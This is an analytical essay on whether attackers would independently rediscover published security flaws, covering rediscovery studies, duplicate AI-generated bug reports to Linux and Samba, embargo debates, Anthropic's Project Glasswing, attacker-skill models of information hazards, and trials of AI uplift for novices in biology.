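No study directly measured how likely an attacker is to independently find a flaw that a well-meaning person has already found. Ozment, Herr and colleagues, and Atefi and colleagues mostly compared people who report flaws with one another, while Ablon and Bogart compared one private group with the public. Two rival intelligence agencies might overlap more than these groups, because they want similar flaws and use similar methods. They might also overlap less, because an agency that already has a few ways into a target has little reason to look for more. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (the VEP is the American government's procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose) also says that critics' main concern is not quite how often secret flaws become public.

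Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that a private group held and asked how many the public found. A publisher needs to know whether a private group already has a flaw found in public, and even a perfect measurement of the first kind wouldn't show that. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a private group holds 100 flaws, public researchers report 1,000 in the same products, and 40 are on both lists. The public has found 40 per cent of the group's flaws, but the group holds only 4 per cent of the flaws that public researchers reported.

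In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the American National Security Agency, showing outsiders part of a real government stockpile. Herr and colleagues note that the leak included five serious flaws, and that someone had already noticed attackers using one of them and a fix was out. They warn against reading much into a rate of one in five, because nobody knows how the leaked flaws compare with the rest of the agency's stock.

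Atefi and colleagues studied attackers more directly by collecting browser flaws that attackers are known to have used. These differed significantly in type from the flaws reported by outside hunters and the browser makers' own teams. If attackers look for different things, a high rate of rediscovery among hunters is weaker evidence of what attackers will find. The collection also omits flaws used only in attacks that nobody noticed.

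With these reservations, the measured rates imply that a whole community of searchers finds a flaw more slowly than the worked example assumed one skilled attacker would. The example gave each attacker an L of 1, and so a 95 per cent chance of finding the flaw within three years. BUSBY's average of 6.9 years corresponds to an L of about 0.145 for all public finders combined, or a 35 per cent chance in three years. For Chromium's stable releases, the rate of duplicates gives an L of about 0.4 if it is spread evenly over the 81 days, and the bunching makes even that too high for the long run. The example therefore overstates the chance that capable attackers would find the flaw anyway, unless they are much better than the public researchers or the flaw is an easy one.

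### Sparse and dense flaws

Rediscovery may be low because flaws are dense, meaning there are so many that searchers seldom find the same one, or because flaws are hard to find. Ablon and Bogart point out that both can be true at once.

Repairing a flaw does less to stop an attacker when the program has many others, because an attacker usually needs only one. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding any given flaw. If the program has three flaws, the attacker has a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one, and repairing one of them cuts that to 19 per cent. If the program has fifty flaws, the chance is 99.5 per cent, and a repair cuts it only to 99.4 per cent.

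According to Ablon and Bogart, Schneier thought in 2014 that flaws were plentiful, while the security analyst Dan Geer thought them sparse enough for the American government to corner the market. The people who sell exploits don't seem worried about running out. One team told Ablon and Bogart that it preferred ordinary code changes to disable its exploits after about eighteen months, so that it could sell its customers new ones. Ablon and Bogart concluded that a serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

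If every flaw were equally easy to find, we could estimate the total from the overlap between searchers. If two people each found 50 flaws and five were the same, there would probably be about 500 in all. But some flaws are much easier to find than others, and the overlap consists mostly of those, so the true total is larger. Rescorla himself thought there might be a few flaws obvious enough for several people to find and many more that hardly anyone would. This would explain why duplicates are common in the first month and why some of BUSBY's exploits lasted a decade. It also suggests that flaws in the same program can be sparse for a beginner and dense for an expert. Fixing the obvious ones would then stop beginners, but experts would move on to harder ones.

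A repair achieves more when it removes a whole class of flaws. One researcher told Ablon and Bogart that a recurring pattern of error was among the most valuable things a flaw-finder could know, but that it was risky to depend on, since anyone else who noticed the pattern could get every instance patched at once. Rescorla thought research into new classes of flaw might well be worthwhile, and criticized only the routine publication of further examples of known ones.

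The argument that wrongdoers would find a flaw anyway is weaker when there are many flaws, because an attacker is unlikely to find that particular one. Publishing it does little for an expert who already knows of others, but it can give a way in to someone who knew of none.

### Simultaneous discovery in science

Scientists were arguing about rediscovery long before software existed. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries made independently by two or more people, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (Merton, 1961) draws on 264 cases to argue that multiple discovery is the normal pattern, and that many discoveries appear to have a single author only because other scientists gave up when they saw that somebody had published first. Rediscoveries of software flaws also go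 uncounted, because a published fix ends further reports.

Lists like these contain only the cases in which rediscovery happened. Price (1963), in *Little Science, Big Science*, imagined a thousand blindfolded men each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples. On average, two or more men reach for the same apple in 264 cases, exactly Merton's total, and the numbers of doubles and triples are also close to Merton's. Only one man reaches for each of another 368 apples, and nobody reaches for the remaining 368. The match shows that a long list of simultaneous discoveries could exist even if most discoveries had only one discoverer. It does not show that science works this way, because nobody knows how many discoveries there were to make.

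Secret discoveries avoid Merton's difficulty, because other researchers don't hear of them and stop working on the problem. The best-known example is public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a different one in 1974. GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997. In 1976 the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea, together with essentially Williamson's method. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman came up with RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method.

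So outsiders caught up within about two to six years, which supports the view that others would have found it anyway. But Rivest, Shamir and Adleman were working from Diffie and Hellman's paper, just as Cocks had started from Ellis's idea. In both cases, a practical method came soon after people learned that one should be possible. If Diffie and Hellman had not published, RSA might have taken much longer.

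Another secret in the same field lasted longer. By 1974, the IBM team that designed a widely used American encryption standard knew of a powerful general technique for attacking ciphers, but kept it to themselves. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990.

These cases came to light after outsiders had found the same thing. An agency that has discovered something nobody else knows has little reason to say so, and failures to rediscover leave no record. Rediscovery was also unusually likely in cryptography, because able people in several countries were working on recognised problems with the same published mathematics. Some forms of misuse get no such attention because few people have thought to look for them. BUSBY's records are valuable partly because they include failures to rediscover. More than half of the group's exploits were still unknown to the public when the records ended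 in March 2016.

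## When many people search with the same AI tools

By 2026, many people were looking for flaws by asking similar questions of the same few large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Two people who ask a model to check the same code often get the same answer. Their discoveries are then no longer independent, so if one of them finds a flaw, the other will probably find it soon.

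Sharing a tool can make searchers much more likely to find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each search turns up ten. If every flaw is equally easy to find, a second searcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding any given flaw that the first one found. But suppose everyone uses the same tool, which has an 80 per cent chance of finding each of ten flaws and about a 2 per cent chance of finding each of the other ninety. A search still turns up ten flaws on average, but the second searcher finds 64 per cent of what the first one found. In the exposure formula, L is much higher for a flaw that a common AI tool has already found than for the average flaw in the same program.

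Stanley (2026), an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, posted *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* to a public security mailing list on 28 April. He was tempted to assume that others could trivially discover any flaw a researcher had found with an LLM, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. He also suspected that the companies running LLMs feed users' prompts and results back into training, so one person's discovery might later surface in another person's session. According to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, the developer Greg Dahlman answered that embargoes last 14 days at most, far less than it takes to train a new model. That is a good answer to the worry about training, but people who ask the same model the same question can still find the same flaw without any information passing between them.

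### Duplicate reports

Linux, a free operating system, runs most of the world's servers. A small team handles reports of security flaws in its kernel, or core, on a private mailing list. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer whose comments Willison (2026) reposted in April, recalled that the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That rose to perhaps ten a week, with worthless AI output accounting for the whole increase. Since the beginning of 2026, the list had received five to ten a day, and most were now correct, so the team brought in more maintainers. The list also received duplicate reports every day, from two people who had found the same bug using the same or slightly different tools. Tarreau said this had never happened before.

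Other maintainers had similar experiences. Lang (2026), of the Linux company Red Hat, replied to Stanley that several independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same flaw within the embargo period. Kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) added that duplicate kernel reports arrived within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026) estimated that Samba, a file-sharing program, had received duplicate reports for "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs.

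These are maintainers' impressions, so Samba's figure of a third is not directly comparable with the 12.7 per cent that Herr and colleagues counted in older data. Some of the duplicates would also have appeared without shared tools. Reports to the kernel list had increased roughly twentyfold, so even if people found flaws at random, each report's chance of having a duplicate within a few days would have risen by about as much. The cause hardly matters for an embargo on a kernel flaw, since somebody else is likely to find the flaw either way. It matters more for obscure software, where too few people search for crowding to produce duplicates, but shared tools can produce them even when only two people search.

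Bagnall noticed that the invalid reports did not duplicate one another. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) describes a similar result from a test in which researchers ran identical AI scans five times. Of the known flaws that the models detected at least once, 85 per cent turned up in all five runs, compared with only 14 per cent of the models' other reports. Many of those other reports were probably false alarms. If so, a duplicate report is evidence both that a flaw is real and that others can find it.

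### The Linux rule

On 6 May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator and lead developer of Linux, proposed a rule that any security bug found with "more or less standard AI tools" is public. He did not mean bugs found with special hardware or the resources of a state. He argued that a bug found with standard tools is by definition not secret. Kroah-Hartman agreed, but wanted to keep full reproducers (working demonstrations of a bug) out of public view. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, quotes both messages and then objects to them.

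On 17 May, Torvalds also gave a practical reason. People who report to a private list can't see one another's reports, so maintainers were spending time sorting duplicates and pointing reporters to fixes made weeks before. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* quotes him calling the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* currently states that anyone who used AI to identify a bug "must treat it as public", on the grounds that such bugs surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day". The rule came in with Linux 7.1, in documentation that Tarreau wrote, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. Reporters should describe the bug publicly but withhold the reproducer, mention that they have one, and let maintainers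 ask for it privately. Anyone unsure whether a bug is serious enough for the security list should still report it privately.

The Linux kernel documentation already allowed public reports of bugs that anyone could find by running a widely available scanning tool, and the new text extends this exception to bugs found with AI tools. But the rule is broader than Torvalds's argument for it, which was about standard tools. The rule also covers a bug that an expert found after weeks of directing a model that hardly anyone else can use.

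Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, went further than the kernel developers. When he led the security team for the programming language Go, he taught new members that reports of flaws deserved special treatment because they contained scarce insight and were made in confidence. He now thinks neither the insight nor the confidentiality is worth much, because maintainers and attackers can each run an LLM themselves, and both then have to work out which of its findings are real. The last point is only partly true, since an attacker needs only one real flaw. In a footnote, Valsorda concedes that not quite "anyone" can run the best models, but he expects open models, which people can download and run themselves, to catch up in one to three months.

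### What an embargo is still worth

Joshua Peisach accepted that anyone could find these bugs but denied that this makes them known. If it did, he wrote, every bug in open source code would already be public, since anyone can read the code. Somebody still has to look, and an announcement creates an attention hazard. His objection is strong when the attackers would not have searched for the bugs themselves.

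Bachmeyer (2026), writing in the thread Stanley started, thought the other side had forgotten the drawbacks of secrecy. Keeping an embargo takes maintainers extra work, which can delay the fix, and it protects them only until someone else runs the same tool. An honest person will then send a duplicate report, but a dishonest one will begin attacks while the maintainers are still keeping the bug secret.

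The exposure formula helps show when each of them is right. The table gives the number of days an attacker can expect to use the flaw before a fix arrives, if the attacker starts searching on the day the finder reports it privately. If the report were public and the fix equally slow, the attacker would have the full 7 or 90 days. Ninety days is the software industry's usual limit for keeping a flaw private, according to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

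| Attacker's average search time | Fix after 7 days | Fix after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.07 days | 10 days |
| 30 days | 0.8 days | 61 days |
| 7 days | 2.6 days | 83 days |
| 1 day | 6.0 days | 89 days |

A 90-day embargo is nearly useless against an attacker who needs a week on average to find the flaw. A public report is better if it brings the fix forward by more than about a week. But if the fix takes only a week, secrecy still cuts the attacker's expected use of the flaw by almost two-thirds. So AI search is a good reason to shorten embargoes, but it justifies abolishing them only if attackers typically find the flaw within a day or so. The table somewhat overstates the benefit of secrecy, because an attacker who began searching when a new model came out may already have the flaw by the time anyone reports it.

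Bachmeyer suggested dropping the embargo and hurrying when a duplicate report arrives. That seems better than a blanket rule based on the use of AI, because a duplicate is evidence about the particular flaw, not just about AI-found flaws in general.

Bagnall raised a different problem, that LLMs make it easier to build an attack from a fix or an announcement. He concluded that everyone who distributes the software should release the fix at the same time, at least if the worry is opportunistic attackers with little skill. In InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy similarly argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so embargoes protect less than they did and projects need to patch and release faster. The two recommendations are hard to combine because coordinating a release among many distributors takes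 time. Bagnall thought the right balance probably depends on how each program reaches its users. Some of his colleagues spend their careers planning upgrades to one large system, while smaller programs on their own machines update unnoticed.

### The Dirty Frag embargo

In May 2026 an embargo on a pair of Linux flaws called Dirty Frag failed on its first day. Together the flaws let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), the researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported them privately to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April and sent proposed fixes to the kernel networking developers' mailing list. On 7 May he gave the details to a private list for Linux distributions, the companies and projects that package Linux for users. Kim's timeline, which a reader quotes in *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early* (2026), records a five-day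 embargo and an agreement to publish everything if a third party published the exploit first.

A third party did so for one of the two flaws that same day. Kim consulted the maintainers and, at their request, published his full account and his own working exploit. According to The Record, he noted that no patch existed yet. Distributions then had to rush out fixes.

The developer who had published first told iTnews that they had used no AI and had noticed the flaw by reading a public code commit, the record of a change to a program. So this was not another case of AI tools leading two people to the same place, although the timing made it look like one. The developer also said they had not known about the embargo: "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into."

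The secret got out through the fix, so the case supports Bagnall's worry about fixes more than Torvalds's argument about AI. The kernel's developers normally work in public, and a five-day embargo among distributions could not hide a change that anyone could already read. A patient person was enough to discover the secret this time, though a model that reads every commit as it appears would make this weakness worse.

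The agreement to publish everything after a leak also had a drawback. The outsider had published an exploit for one flaw, but Kim's release covered both, and one of them still had no fix when iTnews wrote about it the following week. Peisach used the case to illustrate his objection, noting that the publicity had included a website with its own domain name. But owners also learned from the release which components they could switch off to protect themselves, though they would lose some network features. They could not have done that if the agreement had kept Kim silent while an exploit circulated.

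### Do different models find the same flaws?

The case for treating AI discoveries as public depends on how often other people's searches would find the same flaws. *QuiLL* (2025) tested older models on known flaws and found strong overlap in which ones they could identify and correctly explain, but newer results are mixed.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten small, cheap models could find 95 flaws that the AI system of the researchers' company, AISLE, had already discovered in eight open source projects. Each model received the vulnerable code and the names of the files to examine, but no description of the flaw. Over four attempts, with a short briefing on the code, the best model found 65 flaws and the average model 51. Twenty-one flaws were found by every model, and 11 by none. Most of the 21 were in JavaScript and PHP, which programmers use for web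 applications. Nine of the 11 were in C, the language of most of the Linux kernel.

A stronger model's discoveries are harder to repeat. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether other models could find six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release. Even when told which file to examine, GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

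Telling a model which file to examine removes a large part of the search. In November 2026 the security company Echo published a test in which three models instead looked for any flaws they could find in three widely used projects. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model GLM-5.3 identified 121 distinct potential issues between them. Only one issue appeared on all three models' lists, 20 appeared on two, and 100 appeared on just one. An entry picked at random from the three lists therefore has about a 30 per cent chance of appearing on at least one of the others.

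The studies conflict less than they seem to. Simecek and colleagues measured whether a model can recognise a flaw when it looks in the right place. Echo measured whether models that can look anywhere report the same things, and where there are many flaws, they often won't. Echo also compared different models, while Torvalds was complaining about people who run the same ones. Even a single model's results vary between runs. In HoF-Bench, one attempt found on average about two-thirds of what the same model found in four attempts. An attacker who misses a flaw today may therefore find it on another run, and runs are cheap. Echo's whole search with GLM-5.3 cost about $22.

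The kernel's compromise is to describe a bug in public while keeping the reproducer private. A description that names the faulty file gives attackers much the same help that the small models had in HoF-Bench. Judging from those results, the compromise probably works better for hard flaws in C than for easy ones in web code.

Someone who finds a flaw can test whether others could find it too by running a few common models over the same code without hints. If several cheap models find the flaw, it won't stay secret for long, and the priority is to fix it quickly. If only a restricted model finds it, an embargo is still worthwhile. A failed search is weak evidence that others won't find the flaw, because the next run might succeed. Still, earlier researchers had no direct way to test this.

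### Giving defenders the model first

Anthropic applied a version of the "anyway" argument to a whole model. In April 2026 it announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely. The company therefore gave the model first to about fifty organisations that build or maintain important software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 more organisations, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. In October Anthropic opened three levels of access to vetted security teams. By then Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The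 Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). OpenAI has its own vetted-access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

The argument is easier to defend as a case for giving defenders early access to a model than as a case for publication. A company can choose who uses a model on its own servers, so early access works like a private report. The argument still holds only if attackers will get similar models, since otherwise there is no need to hurry, and if defenders can use the head start.

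The evidence for the first condition is good, though the head start may have been shorter than Anthropic implied. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. Its lead in finding flaws was much less clear, because earlier models were already good at this and the surge in discoveries may have owed a lot to the money Glasswing spent on searching. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. By November, GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, was finding valid issues that the newer Mythos 5.1 missed. Some attackers may therefore have been able to find many of the same flaws from the start, but lacked a model that could reliably turn them into attacks.

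Defenders' use of the time has been uneven. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the candidate flaws its models have found in open source software. By 2 November, the count was 37,966. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, some without outside review, and maintainers had patched 629. About two months earlier, when Garrity (2026) examined the count in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, they had patched 421. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to clear the remaining reports, although many are recent and some will turn out to need no fix.

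While a candidate waits in the queue for review, an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaw before the people who could fix it have heard of it. Garrity found 18 cases in which a patch had appeared before Anthropic reported the flaw, and expects more as findings age. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by November Garrity had counted 1,654 duplicates among the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger. Some of these may be repeats of Anthropic's own findings, so they do not give a rate of rediscovery by others.

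Those figures cover open source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Companies that own their code and employ engineers seem to have done better. Across 21 notable organisations, Epoch AI counted 142 per cent more serious flaws made public in April than in the 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. Companies usually publish such flaws with a fix.

Dahlman's main point in April was that AI had reduced the effort of finding flaws much faster than the effort of fixing them, and that shorter embargoes would not change this. Letting AI write the fixes has not closed the gap either. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complex flaws. Both models rarely produced a complete fix without changing how the rest of the program behaved. For simpler flaws, assessing the reports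 may take longer than writing the fixes. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, says that the fix is usually quick once he has confirmed a flaw, but that assessing each report takes hours or days.

Anthropic acknowledged the bottleneck in June and promised to move its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. In October it began letting open source maintainers request scans and sort the results themselves. This shortens Anthropic's queue, but it passes the false alarms on to the maintainers. By early November, Stenberg had worked through 34 of the 45 Glasswing reports he had received. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity.

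## Which attackers a publication helps

A publication helps attackers who can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have had it. An expert who would have found the same flaw a week later gets only a week's head start, and a beginner who can't follow the paper gets no help from it. Most of the benefit goes to attackers with skills between these two levels. People who argue that capable wrongdoers would find the knowledge anyway seldom mention this group.

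Shevlane and Dafoe organise the attacker's side of their framework around these two conditions. Whether attackers would discover the knowledge themselves depends on who has the expertise. In some fields, would-be attackers include some of the most skilled people in the world, while in others nearly everyone with the necessary skill belongs to a community that would not misuse it. Attackers can also learn what the best of them have found if they share it, but those who find a flaw have a reason to keep it secret, because defenders are likely to notice it sooner if more people use it.

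The other condition is absorption capacity. An attacker has to come across the research and understand it, and may still need money, equipment or skills that the paper doesn't supply. Shevlane and Dafoe add that attackers can sometimes use knowledge meant for defenders, as when the design of a detection system shows how to avoid detection.

### The Goldilocks zone

Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "Goldilocks zone" for the range of capability in which attackers can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Let a be the chance that an attacker can use what someone publishes, and d the chance that an attacker able to use it would have got it anyway. The chance that publication gives the attacker a new ability is then

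a × (1 − d)

Both a and d rise with skill. Since a is close to zero for a beginner and 1 − d is close to zero for an expert, the product a(1 − d) is highest at some intermediate level of skill.

The width of the zone depends on the knowledge. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, d is almost zero even for very able attackers, and the zone extends upward to include them. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Einstein case". If the knowledge takes hardly any skill to use, the zone extends downward. This is the "script kiddie" case, after the slang for people who run attack programs that others wrote.

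Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10,000 beginners, 500 competent attackers and 20 experts. About an ordinary paper, assume that 1 per cent of the beginners, 60 per cent of the competent attackers and 95 per cent of the experts can use it. Of those who can, none of the beginners, 5 per cent of the competent attackers and 90 per cent of the experts would have got the knowledge anyway. Adding a finished tool raises the shares who can use the paper to 50, 95 and 100 per cent. The last column describes a paper that has no tool but contains an insight none of these people would otherwise have had.

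| Attackers newly able to do harm | Ordinary paper | Paper with a finished tool | Paper with a unique insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 100 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Competent | 285 | 451 | 300 |
| Experts | 2 | 2 | 19 |

Of the 19 experts who could use the ordinary paper, about 17 would have had the knowledge anyway, so the usual argument is nearly right about them. But the paper gives a new ability to 387 people, only two of whom are experts. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same complaint about the debate over AI that generates text, where people pointed out that hostile states could build such systems themselves. They reply that we should look at wrongdoers as a whole, "rather than cherry-picking the most capable actors".

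The table counts people and doesn't measure how much harm they could do. Nineteen experts with a new insight might do more damage than 5,000 beginners with a tool, especially if the beginners mostly attack well-protected targets.

### Ideas, code and finished tools

An AI paper can come with code and trained weights, and each part of the release helps different people. The idea matters most to very capable attackers who had nearly reached it themselves. The code matters more to less capable attackers, because an expert could write it from the paper. The weights, the numbers a model learns during training, matter most to people who can't afford to train a model.

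Whether attackers "would find it anyway" depends on which attackers we mean. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text, but held back the weights of the larger versions for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same.

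Capable students with enough computing power were able to build a working version of GPT-2 from the published research. That is good evidence against relying on secret weights to stop a well-funded propaganda agency. It provides little evidence about people who could run a finished model but not build one, and none about whether the students could have come up with GPT-2 without OpenAI's research. Shevlane and Dafoe make the general point that many groups may be able to rebuild a model from a paper even when very few people outside the research community could have had the original insight.

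A publisher can use these differences by releasing an idea without the code, much as the Linux kernel's developers now ask people who report a bug to describe it but withhold the working demonstration. This mainly holds back less capable attackers, and it may not do so for long. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a publication without practical tools often leads other people to make them.

### A few experts or many beginners

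Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) apply similar reasoning to biology in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. They argue that researchers can share easily discovered information widely if the likely wrongdoers are few and highly sophisticated, because these wrongdoers probably know it already or soon will, and well-intentioned people may benefit. But if they are numerous and unsophisticated, publicising even easily rediscovered information can be risky, because many of them would never have worked it out.

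Whether to publish therefore depends on who could use the knowledge as well as how easy it is to discover. Lewis and colleagues observe that even with perfect knowledge only something like a state could build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in banking software. Where misuse takes a state's resources, beginners can't do it, so the claim that attackers would find the knowledge anyway has to be true only of states. That makes the claim easier to defend for simple facts. It is still weak for a difficult insight, which a state might have the means to use but not the scientists to discover.

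Whether a result would have been found anyway depends on who would be looking for it. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations published a surprising result about mousepox, a virus related to smallpox, which raised fears of misuse. Other scientists at the same institution replied that the result had been predictable. Predictability is usually an argument for publishing, since others could have worked the result out, but these scientists took it as a reason why nobody should have done the experiment. A result that specialists in the same field could predict may still be far beyond most people who would want to misuse it.

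Lewis and colleagues also suggest looking at what an attacker still lacks. Many kinds of misuse require several pieces of knowledge, and publishing the one that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous, because it removes the largest obstacle. Publishing a piece matters less if the attacker still lacks many others. A missing piece could be a practical skill that scientists seldom write down rather than an experimental result.

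A publisher can't learn from any of this how many attackers there are or how skilled they are. A software company can at least study past attacks. In biology there have been so few attacks that people are largely guessing whether to expect a few experts or many beginners, and those who favour publication have an incentive to guess a few experts.

### Attention hazards

Some attackers could easily find the knowledge but have never thought to look. A publication can help them by drawing their attention to it, even if anyone could have found the knowledge without the publication. Bostrom called this an attention hazard.

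Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. They also report that when the Geneva Protocol of 1925 condemned biological weapons, Japan concluded that the Western powers thought such weapons useful. Japan then developed them and used them in the Second World War.

In these examples, the publicity did harm without teaching anyone a method. Potential attackers learned from it that well-informed enemies took a kind of weapon seriously, and removing the technical details from a warning would not have prevented that. Both examples rest on claims about the motives of secretive organisations, which may have had other reasons, and Lewis and colleagues mention each only briefly. The examples show that attention hazards are possible but don't establish how common they are.

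Officials can't prepare for bioterrorism without discussing it, so an attention hazard alone isn't a sufficient reason for silence. But because of that hazard, the tone and reach of a warning matter as well as its content. Lewis and colleagues add that a late public row over whether scientists should have released something can be especially harmful, because it advertises the information, shows attackers which approaches experts fear most, and rewards researchers who want notoriety.

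Attention can matter even more when the knowledge is easy to use. In the early 2020s, social media videos in the United States publicised a weakness in many Hyundai and Kia cars. The weakness was years old, and an experienced car thief could have known about it. But insurance claims for thefts of these cars rose steeply after the videos spread, and many of the thieves were teenagers. The videos both drew attention to the cars and made them easy to steal, so we can't say how much of the rise came from attention alone. Either way, what experienced thieves already knew was a poor basis for predicting what would happen once teenagers learned it too.

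### Attacks before and after disclosure

The best measurements of what happens after publication come from software. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched records of files that 11 million computers had downloaded, looking for attacks that used flaws before anyone had disclosed them. According to their abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Studying Zero-Day Attacks* (2012), they identified 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to attacks before disclosure. These attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks on these flaws increased by up to 100,000 times.

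At least one attacker already knew about each of the 18 flaws in this sample, so the claim that "wrongdoers already know" was true of all of them. Attacks still multiplied after disclosure. The most likely explanation is that the original attackers had kept the flaws largely to themselves, and disclosure enabled many others to exploit them. Some of the increase may have come from the original attackers, who had less reason to be discreet once the flaws were public and more reason to hurry before people installed a fix.

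The study also provides the strongest argument for disclosure. Before disclosure, attackers had been using these flaws for ten months on average while the victims had no warning. The number of attacks is also a poor measure of harm, because one successful theft of state secrets may matter more than thousands of attempts on computers that already have the fix. And the figure of 100,000 is the largest increase, not the average. Still, the study shows that the attackers who know about a flaw before disclosure can be a tiny fraction of those who would use it if they knew about it.

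Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics*, a security company's round-up of other firms' data, reports that VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on or before the day of publication for 29 per cent of the flaws known to have been exploited in 2025, up from 23.6 per cent in 2024. In data from another firm, Rapid7, 43 per cent of exploited flaws since January 2021 were zero-days. The two firms probably count different flaws in different ways, so the gap between their figures reflects the difficulty of measurement more than the behaviour of attackers.

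In VulnCheck's figures, the first evidence of an attack came after publication for about 71 per cent of exploited flaws. Publication may not have caused all those attacks, because some attackers may have been using the flaws earlier without anyone noticing, as 11 of Bilge and Dumitraş's 18 cases suggest. The figures also leave out flaws with no known exploitation, so they do not show how likely publishing a flaw is to lead to an attack.

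The type of publication matters too. Khalil's *Zero-Day Exploit Statistics* describes a Linux flaw called Copy Fail, which developers patched in April 2026. On 1 May, days after a working exploit became public, the American cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are using. The timing fits the idea that finished code helps people who could not build an attack from a description, though a single case can't rule out that the attackers were already building their own exploits.

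### Is information what holds people back?

If attackers lack skill or equipment, more information may not help them much. Researchers have recently tested this by giving some novices an AI assistant and others only the internet, then comparing their results. The assistant explains published knowledge, so if the novices who have it do much better, that would suggest that finding or understanding information had been an obstacle.

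The largest such trial in a biology laboratory found no clear difference between people with AI and people with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to the two groups. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted a series of tasks modelled on dual-use laboratory work. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent).

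So few people finished that the trial could have missed a considerable effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. The result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems and whose researcher helped to run the trial.

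The group without AI may be more informative about the effect of publication. Its members had the open internet, a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks to use it, yet about 93 per cent did not finish. One more published paper would probably have made little difference to most of them. But determined attackers might spend much longer, and a group of attackers can recruit someone with training.

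Results look very different when the tasks are done on paper or on screen. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on computer-based biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert comparison. Only part of the study was randomised. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for a group using only the internet.

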